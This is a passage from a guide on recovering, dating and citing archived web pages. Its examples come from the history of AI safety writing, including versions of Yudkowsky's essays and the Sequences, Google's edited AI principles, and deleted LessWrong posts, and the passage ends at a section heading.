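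3. Search for a distinctive phrase, in quotation marks. This works even if the page has a new title. Yudkowsky, in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced an essay called "Collective Volition" and said that it was "currently located on the SL4 Wiki". The essay later became known as "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", so a search for the first title could miss later copies. LessWrong Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page quotes a passage from it that includes the words "if we knew more, thought faster", which would make a better search. There is some old evidence that persistence pays. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites a study from 2000 in which between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers had failed. After a partly manual search, the researchers were left with only 3% that they could not find. Those links were at most a few years old,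 however, and a search for a page from 2001 will probably do worse today.

4. Look for quotations in replies and announcements. Yudkowsky's notice about "Collective Volition" survives on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies. It preserves the essay's first title, its location and his description of it as nontechnical, but none of its argument. A long reply on a mailing list may preserve more, because people on the lists often quoted a message in sections and answered each one. The person replying chose what to quote, so such a text is incomplete unless another copy shows otherwise.

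5. Try personal archives. gwern.net has copies of many pages from other sites, some with readers' comments. These copies can be shallow. The one of the home page of Hanson's *Overcoming Bias* has the titles and opening words of recent posts and not the posts themselves. Links to the archive can break too. That copy is in a folder called "doc", so if a link with "docs" in it fails, it is worth removing the "s".

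6. Ask the author, or anyone else who may have a copy. In 2017 the Extropy Institute's website was slow and partly broken, and Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, gathered most of the magazine's issues from elsewhere. Phil Goetz, a LessWrong user, replied that he had scanned seven more, which left only the second issue missing, and asked people to email him. Another user wrote to him and had heard nothing three months later. In 2021 Goetz explained that people had tried to reach him through LessWrong and Facebook, where he checked his messages about once a year, and that nobody had used the email address. Before deciding that a holder won't help, make sure the request went where he or she asked for it.

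A recovered page may be a later version than the one the link originally pointed to. In a comment on Muehlhauser's timeline, a reader asked why a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky mentioned the Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000. The earliest copy anyone had found was a revision from 2000 that added links to the new organization.

### Citing a recovered page

A good citation gives the author, the title, the original address, the address of the archived copy and the date of the snapshot. For the example above, it would list Yudkowsky as the author, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* as the title, the singinst.org address even if it no longer works, and the address of the Wayback Machine copy with the date 5 June 2002. If the text came from a mirror or a private copy, the citation should name whoever keeps it.

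The original address and the date of capture matter because archives change their own links. Perma.cc, run by Harvard Law School's library, makes permanent copies of pages that scholars cite. Its short links contain neither the address nor the date. Its longer links contained both, but they stopped working in February 2020, according to *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021). A reader who has the original address and the date can look for the page in another archive. The list of archived sources at the end of the CJR article is a useful model because it pairs each original address with a Perma.cc link, but it would be better with dates.

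It also helps to quote a short, distinctive phrase exactly, so that the next reader can search for it if every link fails.

It is worth saving a page that is still online before citing it. Of the 5.4 million addresses that the Internet Archive checked, 18% still worked but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Anyone can add a copy with its Save Page Now service. Writers who publish on the web can also use "Robust Links", which *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes. The writer archives the page when citing it and records the details in the link, so a reader can open either the live page or the archived copy.

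## Dating a page or a claim with web archive snapshots

An archived copy of a page proves that its text was online by the date of capture, but the author may have written it a day or ten years earlier.

### How the Wayback Machine makes a capture

The Internet Archive began collecting web pages in 1996 and opened the collection to the public as the Wayback Machine in 2001. Most captures come from a crawler, a program that automatically requests pages from websites' servers. The crawler stores each reply, including its headers (technical lines sent ahead of the page), and records the time. It also adds any links on the page to its list of addresses to visit.

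A page's images, stylesheets (which control the layout) and scripts (programs that run in the reader's browser) are separate files. The crawler may fetch them on a different day from the page itself, because many pages on a site share them and the crawler fetches the pages first.

The address of every capture contains a 14-digit timestamp that gives the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in Universal Time. The timestamp for the archived copy of Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* is 20020605220403, or 22:04:03 on 5 June 2002. When a capture was made just after midnight Universal Time, it was still the previous day in the United States, which can matter when two events are a day apart.

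The timestamp in somebody else's Wayback Machine link needs checking, because if the archive has no capture from the requested time, it redirects to the closest one, earlier or later. A link with "1996" in its address can therefore open a page from 2001. It is safer to open the link and copy the timestamp in the address after the page loads.

### Listing every capture of a page

Entering an address on the Wayback Machine's home page brings up a calendar of its captures, as does replacing the timestamp in a capture's URL with an asterisk. The calendar is enough to find the first and last captures, but for a page with hundreds of them, the Archive's index, called the CDX server, is faster. It returns one line per capture, with the timestamp, the HTTP status code and a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

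The status code shows whether the crawler received a page, a redirect or an error. Two captures with the same digest are identical, so a reader looking for changes can skip to the captures where the digest differs from the previous one. Many of these changes are trivial, such as a new date in the footer. The Wayback Machine's "Changes" tool highlights the differences between two captures.

Other archives may have earlier copies. *Memento* (Van de Sompel, Balakireva and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way for software to request a page by its original address and a date, so that readers wouldn't have to search each archive separately. Several archives adopted it, and web archiving researchers still call an archived copy a "memento".

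### What the captures prove about a date

The first capture of a page gives the latest date its text could have been written. The earliest date has to come from other evidence. If the text mentions an event, the author probably wrote that sentence after it. An announcement on a mailing list can show when a page went up. The stored headers sometimes include a last-modified date, which shows that the file existed by then, although moving a site to a new server can reset that date.

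Two captures with different wording narrow down when a page changed. If a sentence is missing from a March capture and present in a June one, somebody added it to the page between those dates. The sentence itself may be older, since the author could have copied it from an email or another page.

A lack of captures is weak evidence that a page did not exist. A page first captured in 2003 may have been online since 1998 without any crawler finding it, particularly if few other sites linked to it.

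### Pages assembled from different years

The Wayback Machine reconstructs a page by taking the page itself from one capture and filling in images and other files from whichever captures are closest in time. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found that these files could be several years older or newer than the page, while the reader normally saw only the page's date. Researchers call the result a "temporal violation" if the combination never existed on the live web.

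The same three researchers measured the problem a year later in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*. At most 17.9% of the archived pages they examined were complete and showed a combination of parts that could have existed at the time.

This matters less for someone quoting an early essay, because a plain page from the 1990s has all its text in the main file, and the timestamp applies to that whole file. The risk is greater for someone describing how the page looked or quoting words in an image, such as a banner or a scanned letter.

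For many newer pages, the server sends a nearly empty file and a script that fetches the text from somewhere else. An archive can then combine a page from one day with text from another. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) reports almost 15,000 captures of CNN's home page from 2015 and 2016 in which the page and the stories under the main headline were more than two days apart. Readers are unlikely to notice, because a story from the wrong day looks like any other story.

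The 2014 framework offers a way to check a doubtful file. Suppose the Wayback Machine shows a page captured in June 2002 with a chart captured in March 2003. If the chart's last-modified date is in 2001, that version already existed in June 2002. If the chart was also captured in 2001 and the two copies are identical, it probably didn't change in between. Without either kind of evidence, it's better not to describe the chart as part of the 2002 page. The "About this capture" panel on an archived page lists how far each file's capture date is from the page's own.

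Web archives fail to capture some of the files a page needs, and the missing files can change how the page displays (*Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests*, 2022). An empty space on an archived page is therefore weak evidence that the live page had nothing there.

### Removals, gaps and attacks

Site owners can ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages. The Wayback Machine then displays a notice that the address "has been excluded", which differs from its notice for an address it has never archived. Recording which notice appears is useful because an excluded page may have captures that the public can't see, and the Archive may restore them later.

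The Archive's software can also exclude captures without a decision by staff. In 2018 the Archive described a case in which a journalist's lawyers had asked it to take down captures of her old blog, saying that someone had tampered with the posts. Staff found no sign of tampering in the Archive's copies and declined. Somebody later added an instruction to the live blog's robots.txt file, and the software automatically removed the captures from view.

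Organizations that subscribe to Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for building collections, can also delete pages or make them private. Their captures normally go into the Wayback Machine with the same timestamp, so a copy in each is the same capture and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Gaps in crawling can be large even for famous sites. Nieman Lab counted the Wayback Machine's captures of 100 major news home pages in 2025 and found 1.2 million from January to mid-May, but fewer than 150,000 from then until the start of October. The Wayback Machine's director blamed a breakdown in some of its archiving projects. A reader who saw only the capture calendar for one of those sites might have guessed that the publisher had started blocking crawlers in May.

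Deliberate tampering is possible, although it is much less likely than any of these problems. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017), in *Rewriting History*, showed that an attacker could change what readers saw on an archived page without breaking into the archive. One of their attacks works as follows:

1. The attacker finds an archived page that calls for a script from another domain, where the archive never captured the script and the domain's registration has lapsed.
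2. The attacker registers the domain, puts a new script at the old address and gets the archive to capture it.
3. When someone opens the old page, the Wayback Machine looks for the closest capture of the script. The attacker's is the only one, so the reader's browser runs it, and the script can replace any text on the page.

This attack doesn't change the stored page. Anyone who suspects it can add "id_" after the timestamp to retrieve the file as the crawler received it, then read the source code instead of the displayed page. Pages without scripts aren't vulnerable, and these include a good deal of writing from the 1990s.

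### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Web archives will have more gaps for recent years than for 2015, because publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive. They say they are worried that AI companies will collect training data from the archived copies. In August 2025 Reddit said that it would let the Wayback Machine capture only its home page, which leaves out posts, comments and user profiles. In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that the *New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and that the *Guardian* had limited access to its archived articles. Nieman Lab also found 241 news sites in nine countries whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Most of those sites belonged to a single American newspaper company.

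For the history of AI safety, the loss of Reddit snapshots is probably more serious than the loss of newspaper snapshots. A newspaper usually keeps its own archive and prints corrections, but Reddit users edit and delete their comments freely, so an outside copy may be the only evidence of what someone first wrote.

Many people turned to archive.today, a separate service with an anonymous operator, for pages that the Wayback Machine couldn't capture. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop using it and to remove more than 695,000 links to it. One reason was that the site had used its visitors' browsers to flood a blogger's website with traffic after he wrote about who might be running archive.today. The other was evidence that the operator had altered the text of some captures to insert the blogger's name.

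The known alterations on archive.today concern one personal dispute, and most of its copies are probably accurate. But people usually trust an archive because it has no stake in what a page contains, and this operator changed pages in which he or she had a stake. A copy on archive.today is still useful for finding the wording of a lost page, but anything contested should be confirmed with a second copy from another source.

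### Which parts of "Staring into the Singularity" date from 1996

The mention of the Singularity Institute in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" puzzled a reader of Muehlhauser's timeline. The Institute was founded in 2000, so at least part of the copy that readers usually find must have been written after 1996.

The essay itself dates from 1996. On 18 November, in a message titled *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians list that he had "created and published" the page and another called "Algernon's Law". He described the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. The surviving copy of the announcement lacks the link, but his signature on a 3 December message gives the address, a file called singularity.html in his folder on tezcat.com.

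By September 1998 the address had changed. The signature in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gives a pobox.com address with the file name "singul_arity.html", so a search for the name without the underscore would miss it. Pobox sold forwarding addresses, so a capture there may contain only a redirect to the page's location at the time. In the same message Yudkowsky wrote of the essay that he had got "large chunks of it wrong", which gave him a reason to revise it later.

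The earliest version of *Staring into the Singularity* that LessWrong readers reported finding was a revision from 2000. The bookmarking site Upcarta lists a later version, Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, with the date 27 May 2001 and a link to a Wayback Machine copy. If that date is right, the passages about the Institute in version 1.2.5 were written between roughly mid-2000 and 27 May 2001. The earlier limit is slightly uncertain, since a founder can write about an organization before it formally exists. The archived copy's timestamp would be firmer evidence for the later limit than Upcarta's date.

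Yudkowsky revised other pages in the same way. He kept the copyright years 1999 and 2000 at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) but added a note that much of the document had become obsolete since the Institute's creation in July 2000. The page was last modified on 25 April 2001. Here readers can at least tell from the note that the text was written at more than one time.

A capture of the tezcat.com page from 1996 or 1997 would settle the wording of "Staring into the Singularity", and that address is the first one to try. Until someone finds such a capture, the best evidence is quotations by Yudkowsky and others.

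The most useful quotation is in Yudkowsky's message of 3 December 1996, fifteen days after the announcement. Replying to a critic, he copied out what he called "the first paragraph" of the essay's definition of smartness, which begins "Smartness is the measure of what you see as obvious". The whole paragraph can therefore safely be dated to 1996. A second passage follows, on the "Perceptual Transcend", the point at which everything a mind could previously invent becomes obvious to it, and everything it could previously comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect. He set this passage off in the same way but did not name its source. The wording is certainly his from 1996, and finding it in a later copy of the essay would make it very likely that the essay was its source.

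Printed books provide another check, because nobody can revise a copy once it is sold. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, complained that Damien Broderick's new book quoted one or two sentences from the essay, on "social science", without the reasoning that led up to them. The essay therefore contained those sentences before the review of 12 August 1997, and the book has their exact wording. They may have been added after November 1996, so "by 1997" is the accurate date.

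A third quotation may also come from the essay, but the evidence isn't enough to establish this. In June 2001 Yudkowsky recited from memory a sentence containing "gosh-wow" that Broderick had quoted in *The Spike*. Yudkowsky didn't name the work it came from, and it's unclear which edition of the book he meant.

The essay's most famous lines are the hardest to date. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied them from Yudkowsky's site in October 2005. In them, Yudkowsky argues that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. He then invites readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and the power of the human brain, and writes that "the numbers match in: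 2021".

Yudkowsky's numbers in November 1996 look different. Ten days after announcing the essay, he summarized its argument in a message to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. That message, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), has computers doubling in power every eighteen months and the Singularity arriving in about 2025. A reader could easily conclude that he later rewrote the passage and moved the date forward by four years.

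The arithmetic suggests that 2021 is when computers match the human brain and 2025 is when their growth runs away. The 1996 message put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and computers of the time at 10^12, a 100,000-fold gap. Closing it takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, which leads to 2021. After that the AIs speed up their own research, and the doublings take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and so on. These add up to three years, which gives a date of about 2025 after rounding.

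So the date of 2021 could well have been on the original page. It doesn't fit a two-year doubling time, which would put the match at about 2030 starting from the 1996 figures. But "the current doubling time" is a separate question in the passage, so the two-year figure may have been used only to keep the illustration simple. This removes the main reason for doubting that the lines are from 1996, though it doesn't prove that they are. An early capture could still settle the question.

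| Passage | Earliest dated evidence | How to quote it |
|---|---|---|
| "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" | Announcement of 18 November 1996 | As 1996, citing the announcement |
| Definition of smartness | Message of 3 December 1996, which names the essay | As the essay's wording in 1996 |
| "Perceptual Transcend" | Same message, no source named | As Yudkowsky's wording in 1996 |
| Sentences on social science | *The Spike*, by August 1997 | As the essay's wording by 1997 |
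| Two-year doublings and 2021 | Papworth, October 2005 | As a later version, possibly from 1996 |
| Mentions of the Singularity Institute | Version 1.2.5, May 2001 | As 2000 or 2001 |

Anyone quoting the rest of the essay should give the version number and the date of the capture, and avoid "Yudkowsky wrote in 1996".

### Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

Company websites change more often than old essays, sometimes without any announcement. In early February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles page, which since 2018 had set out what the company would and wouldn't do with AI. Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck reported the change in the *Washington Post* on Tuesday 4 February. They used an Internet Archive copy to show that the old wording was still on the page the previous Thursday.

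The older capture has a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which lists four categories: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that contravenes international law and human rights. The newer capture does not have this section. It still mentions international law and human rights, but in a promise to use "appropriate human oversight" and other measures to keep Google's work in line with them.

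These two captures show that the page changed between 30 January and 4 February 2025. Google published a blog post about its approach to responsible AI on 4 February, so the new page probably went up that day, but the captures alone don't prove it.

A Google spokesperson declined to answer the *Post*'s specific questions about weapons and surveillance and referred the reporters to the blog post. In it, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They gave a reason for a change of approach but did not discuss the deleted section.

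In this case, Google itself corroborates the archived copy. It left its 2018 announcement of the principles online, with the original list intact, and added a note at the top directing readers to the newer version. The announcement ruled out weapons but said that Google would continue working with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Google never promised to stay out of military work, so the captures can't be cited as proof that it abandoned such a promise.

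## Choosing which version of the Sequences to quote

The Sequences are essays on reasoning, science, ethics and AI that Yudkowsky posted to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong between 2006 and 2009. MIRI made a book from them, *Rationality*, in which Rob Bensinger describes the book as a long introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of effective altruism. Anyone who writes about those groups is likely to quote it.

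MIRI revised the Sequences for an ebook in 2015 and part of them again for print in 2018. LessWrong has since put the 2018 wording on some of its pages but kept the original dates. A reader who quotes one of those pages and cites its date can misdate Yudkowsky's words by more than ten years.

### From blog posts to an ebook

About half of the essays belonged to themed series called "sequences", according to the Alignment Forum's *Original sequences*, an index of the older groupings. Some essays, such as "The Robbers Cave Experiment", are in more than one series. The name of a sequence may not be enough to find an essay, so a citation should name the essay itself.

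*Timeline of the rationality community* quotes a notice about the LessWrong beta dated 26 February 2009, and the older essays moved to the site some time after that. Any essay by Yudkowsky there with an earlier date nearly always comes from Overcoming Bias. The beta was a first test of voting, so the scores on these essays date from after the move.

MIRI published the ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. It has 333 of the essays, in 26 sequences lettered A to Z and grouped into six books, and runs to about 600,000 words. That is a little under half of what Yudkowsky wrote on the two blogs.

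Bensinger, who edited the book, included 58 posts that had never been in a named sequence and built four sequences almost entirely from essays that nobody had grouped before. A comparison with the older index suggests that these four are "Fragile Purposes", "Lawful Truth", "Fake Preferences" and "Quantified Humanism". He also expanded, cut or rearranged several other sequences and renamed some essays, so a title that seems to be missing from the book may be there under another name.

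He also checked the essays for consistency, so that people could read them straight through, and some of the wording changed in the process. An early reader complained that the book seemed "neutered", citing a line about messing around with the teenage daughter of Wulky, an invented character, which had become a line about insulting Wulky. The reader preferred the original because it was concrete. The change also matters to historians, because anyone judging the blog's tone from the book would think it milder than it was.

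Five supplementary essays in the ebook, including "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem", come from Yudkowsky's own website rather than the blogs. He wrote them between 2003 and 2008. Bensinger wrote the introductions to the six books, so a quotation from an introduction is his and dates from 2015 at the earliest.

The names of the parts are easy to confuse. "Map and Territory" is the title of one of the four "core sequences" in the older index, the first book of the 2015 ebook, and a 2018 print volume, each with different contents.

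### Which essays on AI are missing

The ebook includes several essays on AI that the older index doesn't list, such as "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", "Dreams of AI Design" and "Magical Categories". But it leaves out nearly all of Yudkowsky's side of his 2008 debate with Hanson, including "The First World Takeover", "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff", "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" and "Sustained Strong Recursion". It also omits "Nonperson Predicates", an essay in the older index on how an AI could avoid creating conscious beings when it models people.

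The book does include one relevant essay under a new title, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Yudkowsky posted it in June 2008 as "Optimization and the Singularity". The later title could mislead a historian tracing when he stopped using the word "singularity".

Someone who reads only the ebook will find a good deal about why human values are hard to specify, but little of Yudkowsky's case that an AI could improve itself very quickly. They could wrongly conclude that he made that case only briefly, or that he had dropped it by 2015. MIRI had published the debate as a separate book two years earlier, which may be why Bensinger left its essays out.

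People sometimes also used the name "the Sequences" for an unofficial ebook made years before MIRI's. It has every post Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2010, in date order. One reader realized what it was only after noticing that it had Yudkowsky's half of the argument with Hanson but not Hanson's replies. Because it is older than the 2015 edit, a surviving copy would be useful for checking what the blog posts said.

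### What LessWrong's pages contain now

In December 2018 MIRI published new editions of the first two books, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, in print and as ebooks. According to MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018), they were aimed more at new readers and put less weight on "extreme fidelity" to the blog posts. The first sequence, "Predictably Wrong", was substantially rewritten. Important links that had been hidden behind a word or phrase were written out, and each volume gained a glossary.

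The editors also dropped some essays. They removed "The Robbers Cave Experiment" because the researchers' methods and motives had turned out to be poor. They removed all but one essay of the "Against Doublethink" sequence, mostly to make the book shorter and cheaper. So an essay's absence from the 2018 edition doesn't show that Yudkowsky or MIRI had come to reject it.

MIRI promised the other four volumes "over the coming months". Readers were still asking about them years later, and a member of the LessWrong team replied that they might come out within a year or never.

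A few weeks after the first two volumes appeared, LessWrong replaced the text of the matching posts with the new wording. A small icon next to the date on those posts opens their earlier versions. The site also began to mark comments written about an older version, since many of them discussed wording that had been removed.

The other four books had no 2018 edition for LessWrong to copy, and it seems to have kept the blog wording for their essays. The ebook's wording is easiest to see at Read the Sequences (readthesequences.com), which a LessWrong user built from the 2015 text.

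| Where | Essays in the first two books | Essays in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong today | 2018 wording, with older versions behind the icon | Blog wording, sometimes with later notes |
| 2015 ebook | 2015 wording | 2015 wording |
| Read the Sequences | 2015 wording, with corrections | 2015 wording, with corrections |
| 2018 editions | 2018 wording | No known volumes |

The entry for LessWrong's pages on the other four books relies partly on the comparison below, which covers only one essay. Before quoting another essay, it is worth checking a few of its sentences against Read the Sequences.

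### Three versions of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A user whose mother is in a burning building tries to save her by asking for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky argues that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares all of the wisher's values, and that those values are too complex to list. People still cite the essay in arguments about AI.

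MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives 24 November 2007 as the date the essay was posted on Overcoming Bias. The rerun page itself has a later date because it was part of a project that reposted the Sequences one at a time for new discussion.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* belongs to the third of the six books, so the 2018 edition doesn't affect it. The table compares LessWrong's text of the essay from mid-2026 with the text on Read the Sequences.

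| Passage | LessWrong | Read the Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Above the essay | Long note signed "EY, May 2024" | No note |
| The explosion | "BOOM!" | "Boom!" |
| A comparison with arithmetic | "programming an Arithmetic Expert Systems" | "programming Arithmetic Expert Systems" |
| What the genie may choose | "a path through time which leads" | "a path through time that leads" |
| The user's cry for help | Its own paragraph | End of the previous paragraph |
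| Punctuation | Three spaced hyphens used as dashes | Long dashes, and four commas added or removed |

These differences are tiny in an essay of nearly 2,000 words. None of them changes the argument, and a quotation from either text will do for most purposes.

The stray "an" before "Arithmetic Expert Systems" helps show where the texts came from. LessWrong's list of errata for the first edition of the ebook includes the same mistake. Two editors are unlikely to have made it independently, so the ebook probably copied it from the post that Yudkowsky published in 2007. Read the Sequences doesn't have it, so whoever prepared that text must have corrected it or used a corrected copy.

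That is good indirect evidence that LessWrong's page preserves the blog wording, but it is only one phrase. A snapshot of the Overcoming Bias page from 2007 or 2008 would be better, because it would also show any changes made when the post moved to LessWrong. A reader with such a snapshot could start by comparing the passages in the table, then the rest.

A mistake can also remain in both versions after corrections. Both texts misspell the first name of Terri Schiavo, an American woman at the center of a legal dispute over life support, as "Terry". The errata list includes the same misspelling, but only under "Magical Categories". Apparently nobody searched the other essays for it.

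The 2024 note is the only difference between the versions that could seriously mislead a reader. In it, Yudkowsky objects to reading the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and explains that the essay is about how complex those values are. The note is good evidence of how he understood the essay in May 2024, and it may well be accurate about what he meant in 2007. But because he didn't write it in 2007, a quotation from it needs its own date.

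The comments, which the ebook omits, are another reason to look at the blog version. Under the post, a reader named Eric doubted that anyone would build a device whose effects its users couldn't predict. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could wish for more powerful ones, leading to "an explosion of optimization power" that trial and error could not control. His reply connects the device to his worries about self-improving AI more directly than the essay does.

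### Mistakes in only one format

A strange sentence or formula may be a fault in one file and not the author's mistake. The worst example on LessWrong's errata list is in the Kindle version of "Conservation of Expected Evidence", which gives this formula:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H,¬E) × P(¬E)

The PDF correctly has P(H|¬E) where the Kindle version has P(H,¬E). P(H|¬E) is the probability that a hypothesis H is true if a piece of evidence E doesn't turn up, while P(H,¬E) is the probability that H is true *and* E doesn't turn up. P(H,¬E) already takes account of how likely E is to be missing, so multiplying it by P(¬E) counts that twice.

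Suppose the evidence turns up half the time, and the hypothesis is 80% likely when it does and 40% likely when it doesn't. The correct formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 60%. The Kindle formula changes the second term to 0.2 × 0.5, which lowers the total to 50%. A critic who had read only the Kindle version could accuse Yudkowsky of getting basic probability wrong.

The EPUB version garbles some exponents. In "Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words", 2^(2^40) becomes 2^240, which has 73 digits instead of about 331 billion. The same fault affects a number in "Magical Categories". The PDF is better for mathematics, though one quotation mark in "Making History Available" faces the wrong way.

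Even two copies in the same format may differ. Soon after the release, a reader reported that some links in the Kindle version didn't work. MIRI fixed the file, but people who had already bought it had to download it again to get the corrected version. It therefore helps to cite the format and, if possible, the download date.

The list marks some mistakes as "addressed", which means someone had corrected them in the files for the planned print edition. For essays in the last four books, those corrections may never have reached print.

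### Which version to use

The best source for what Yudkowsky said in 2008 is the earliest snapshot of the Overcoming Bias post, cited with its date. If there is no snapshot, the best substitute for an essay in the first two books is the oldest version available through the icon on its LessWrong page. For other essays, the current LessWrong page will usually do, leaving out any notes added later. The comments are also worth reading, since he sometimes clarified or extended an argument there.

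The ebook, preferably the PDF, is the version to quote for what Yudkowsky stood by in 2015. An essay's inclusion shows that he was willing to republish it, not that he still agreed with every sentence. In the preface he wrote that, looking back, he saw "a large number of things I did completely wrong". An essay's omission is even weaker evidence of his views, because more than half of his blog writing isn't in the book.

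Establishing what most readers have read is harder, because there are no figures comparing the versions. The best guide is when and how someone found the essay. Someone who found it in 2010 read the blog text, and someone who bought the ebook in 2016 read Bensinger's edit. People who follow a link today will usually land on LessWrong. Posts linking to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" run from November 2007 to May 2026, and anyone who followed one of those links before May 2024 saw the page without Yudkowsky's note.

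### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate as a book

MIRI's 2013 book of the debate discloses more about its editing. The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky mentions "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations". Each chapter gives the date of the original post and a link to it. The book includes only comments by the debaters, and ellipses at the beginning or end of some comments suggest cuts.

Some of the changes predate the book. On 16 November 2008, in a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that might let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky complained in a comment that Hanson was misusing "unfriendly", and quoted the sentence that used it to mean "letting one competitor severely dominate all others". Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. The chapter has the new version, and the old one appears in the book only in Yudkowsky's quotation.

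Hanson also told Yudkowsky that he had edited the list "to include many of your suggestions". Yudkowsky had proposed adding "trust-busting", and the list in the book has an entry called "Anti-Trust", so the idea probably came from Yudkowsky even though it now appears under Hanson's name. An early snapshot might not show the original text, because Hanson seems to have made both changes while the discussion was still going on, perhaps before any crawler reached the page.

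## Using posts that were deleted, moderated or retracted

Most versions of the Sequences are still easy to find, but historians know some other posts and comments only through copies that other people kept. Before using such a copy, it helps to establish who removed the original. An author may delete a post out of embarrassment, boredom or a change of mind, but if a moderator removed it, that is evidence of what the site would not allow.

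Deleting a comment by choice and deleting it on request are easy to confuse. One LessWrong user objected that nobody should have asked a member called Roko to delete a comment. The user later added a correction at the top, because Roko had revealed that nobody had asked him.

### Five kinds of removal and their traces

| What happened | What a later reader sees on LessWrong | Where to look next |
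|---|---|---|
| The author deleted the text | A gap in the thread, or nothing | Replies that quote it |
| A moderator removed it | A "comment deleted" marker, or nothing | The moderation log, then the author |
| The author retracted a comment | The full text with a line through it | The replies, which may give the reason |
| The author edited it without notice | An ordinary page | Earlier versions of a post; snapshots for a comment |
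| The author returned a post to draft | An error message | The author, who still has the text |

An author can also take down a whole site, as Scott Alexander did with his blog Slate Star Codex in 2020. In other cases, a post stays up but no longer shows its author's name. On GreaterWrong, LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page lists a post from April 2024 with "[deleted]" in place of the author, who probably closed the account without deleting the post.

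Asking the author for a text is worthwhile even if a moderator removed it. LessWrong's moderators have said they always let authors see their own deleted text.

Copying a page as plain text can hide a retraction, because strikethrough formatting is lost. In a 2015 LessWrong discussion, a commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had banned Roko, and another user pointed out that he had banned only the topic. The commenter replied "Thanks, fixed!", apparently after striking out "Roko" and adding "discussion of the basilisk". In a plain-text copy, the deleted and added words run together as "Rokodiscussion of the basilisk".

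Personal blogs often keep no record of changes, so the only account of a deletion may come from an opponent. A writer for The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, described how the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov removed a comment critical of him, then his own jab at the magazine's blog, and finally the whole post. The writer noticed the last deletion within an hour or two, so the account is good evidence for the order of events. It is weaker evidence on whether the missing comment was fair, because Anissimov had just attacked the writer.

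### What LessWrong and the EA Forum record

LessWrong has a public moderation log, which probably dates from June 2018 because the site's *LW moderation* page lists an update from that month with "Moderation Log" in its title. The log may therefore not include anything that moderators removed in LessWrong's first nine years.

LessWrong's log of deleted comments lists each comment's author, the post, who deleted the comment, the date, whether the deletion was public, and the reason, but not the comment itself. A stored copy from about the summer of 2024 lists ten deletions. Three were public, and each has a reason. One comment was a duplicate, and the other two had been deleted by their authors. The other seven deletions have no reason listed, so the log often can't establish why a comment was deleted.

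The same page shows the opening lines of posts that LessWrong rejected, many of them by newcomers. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* had proposed such a list to make decisions about quality more open. As a result, historians can read the start of a post that the site never accepted, but not a comment that was public for a week before it was removed.

The EA Forum collects its moderators' warnings and bans in a feed called *Moderator Comments*. One entry bans a user for six months for "flamebait and trolling", and another reports that a banned user had come back under a new account. The feed is a good record of penalties and the reasons for them. To see what the user wrote, a reader has to open the original thread, and the comment may no longer be there.

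Wiki pages have the fullest histories. The history of the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* page gives the date, editor and size of each change. An edit on 22 September 2020 added 14,727 characters, with the note "re-added all missing quotes". Anyone who read the page just before that date saw LessWrong's account of its most famous deletion without much of the evidence.

### The removal of Roko's post

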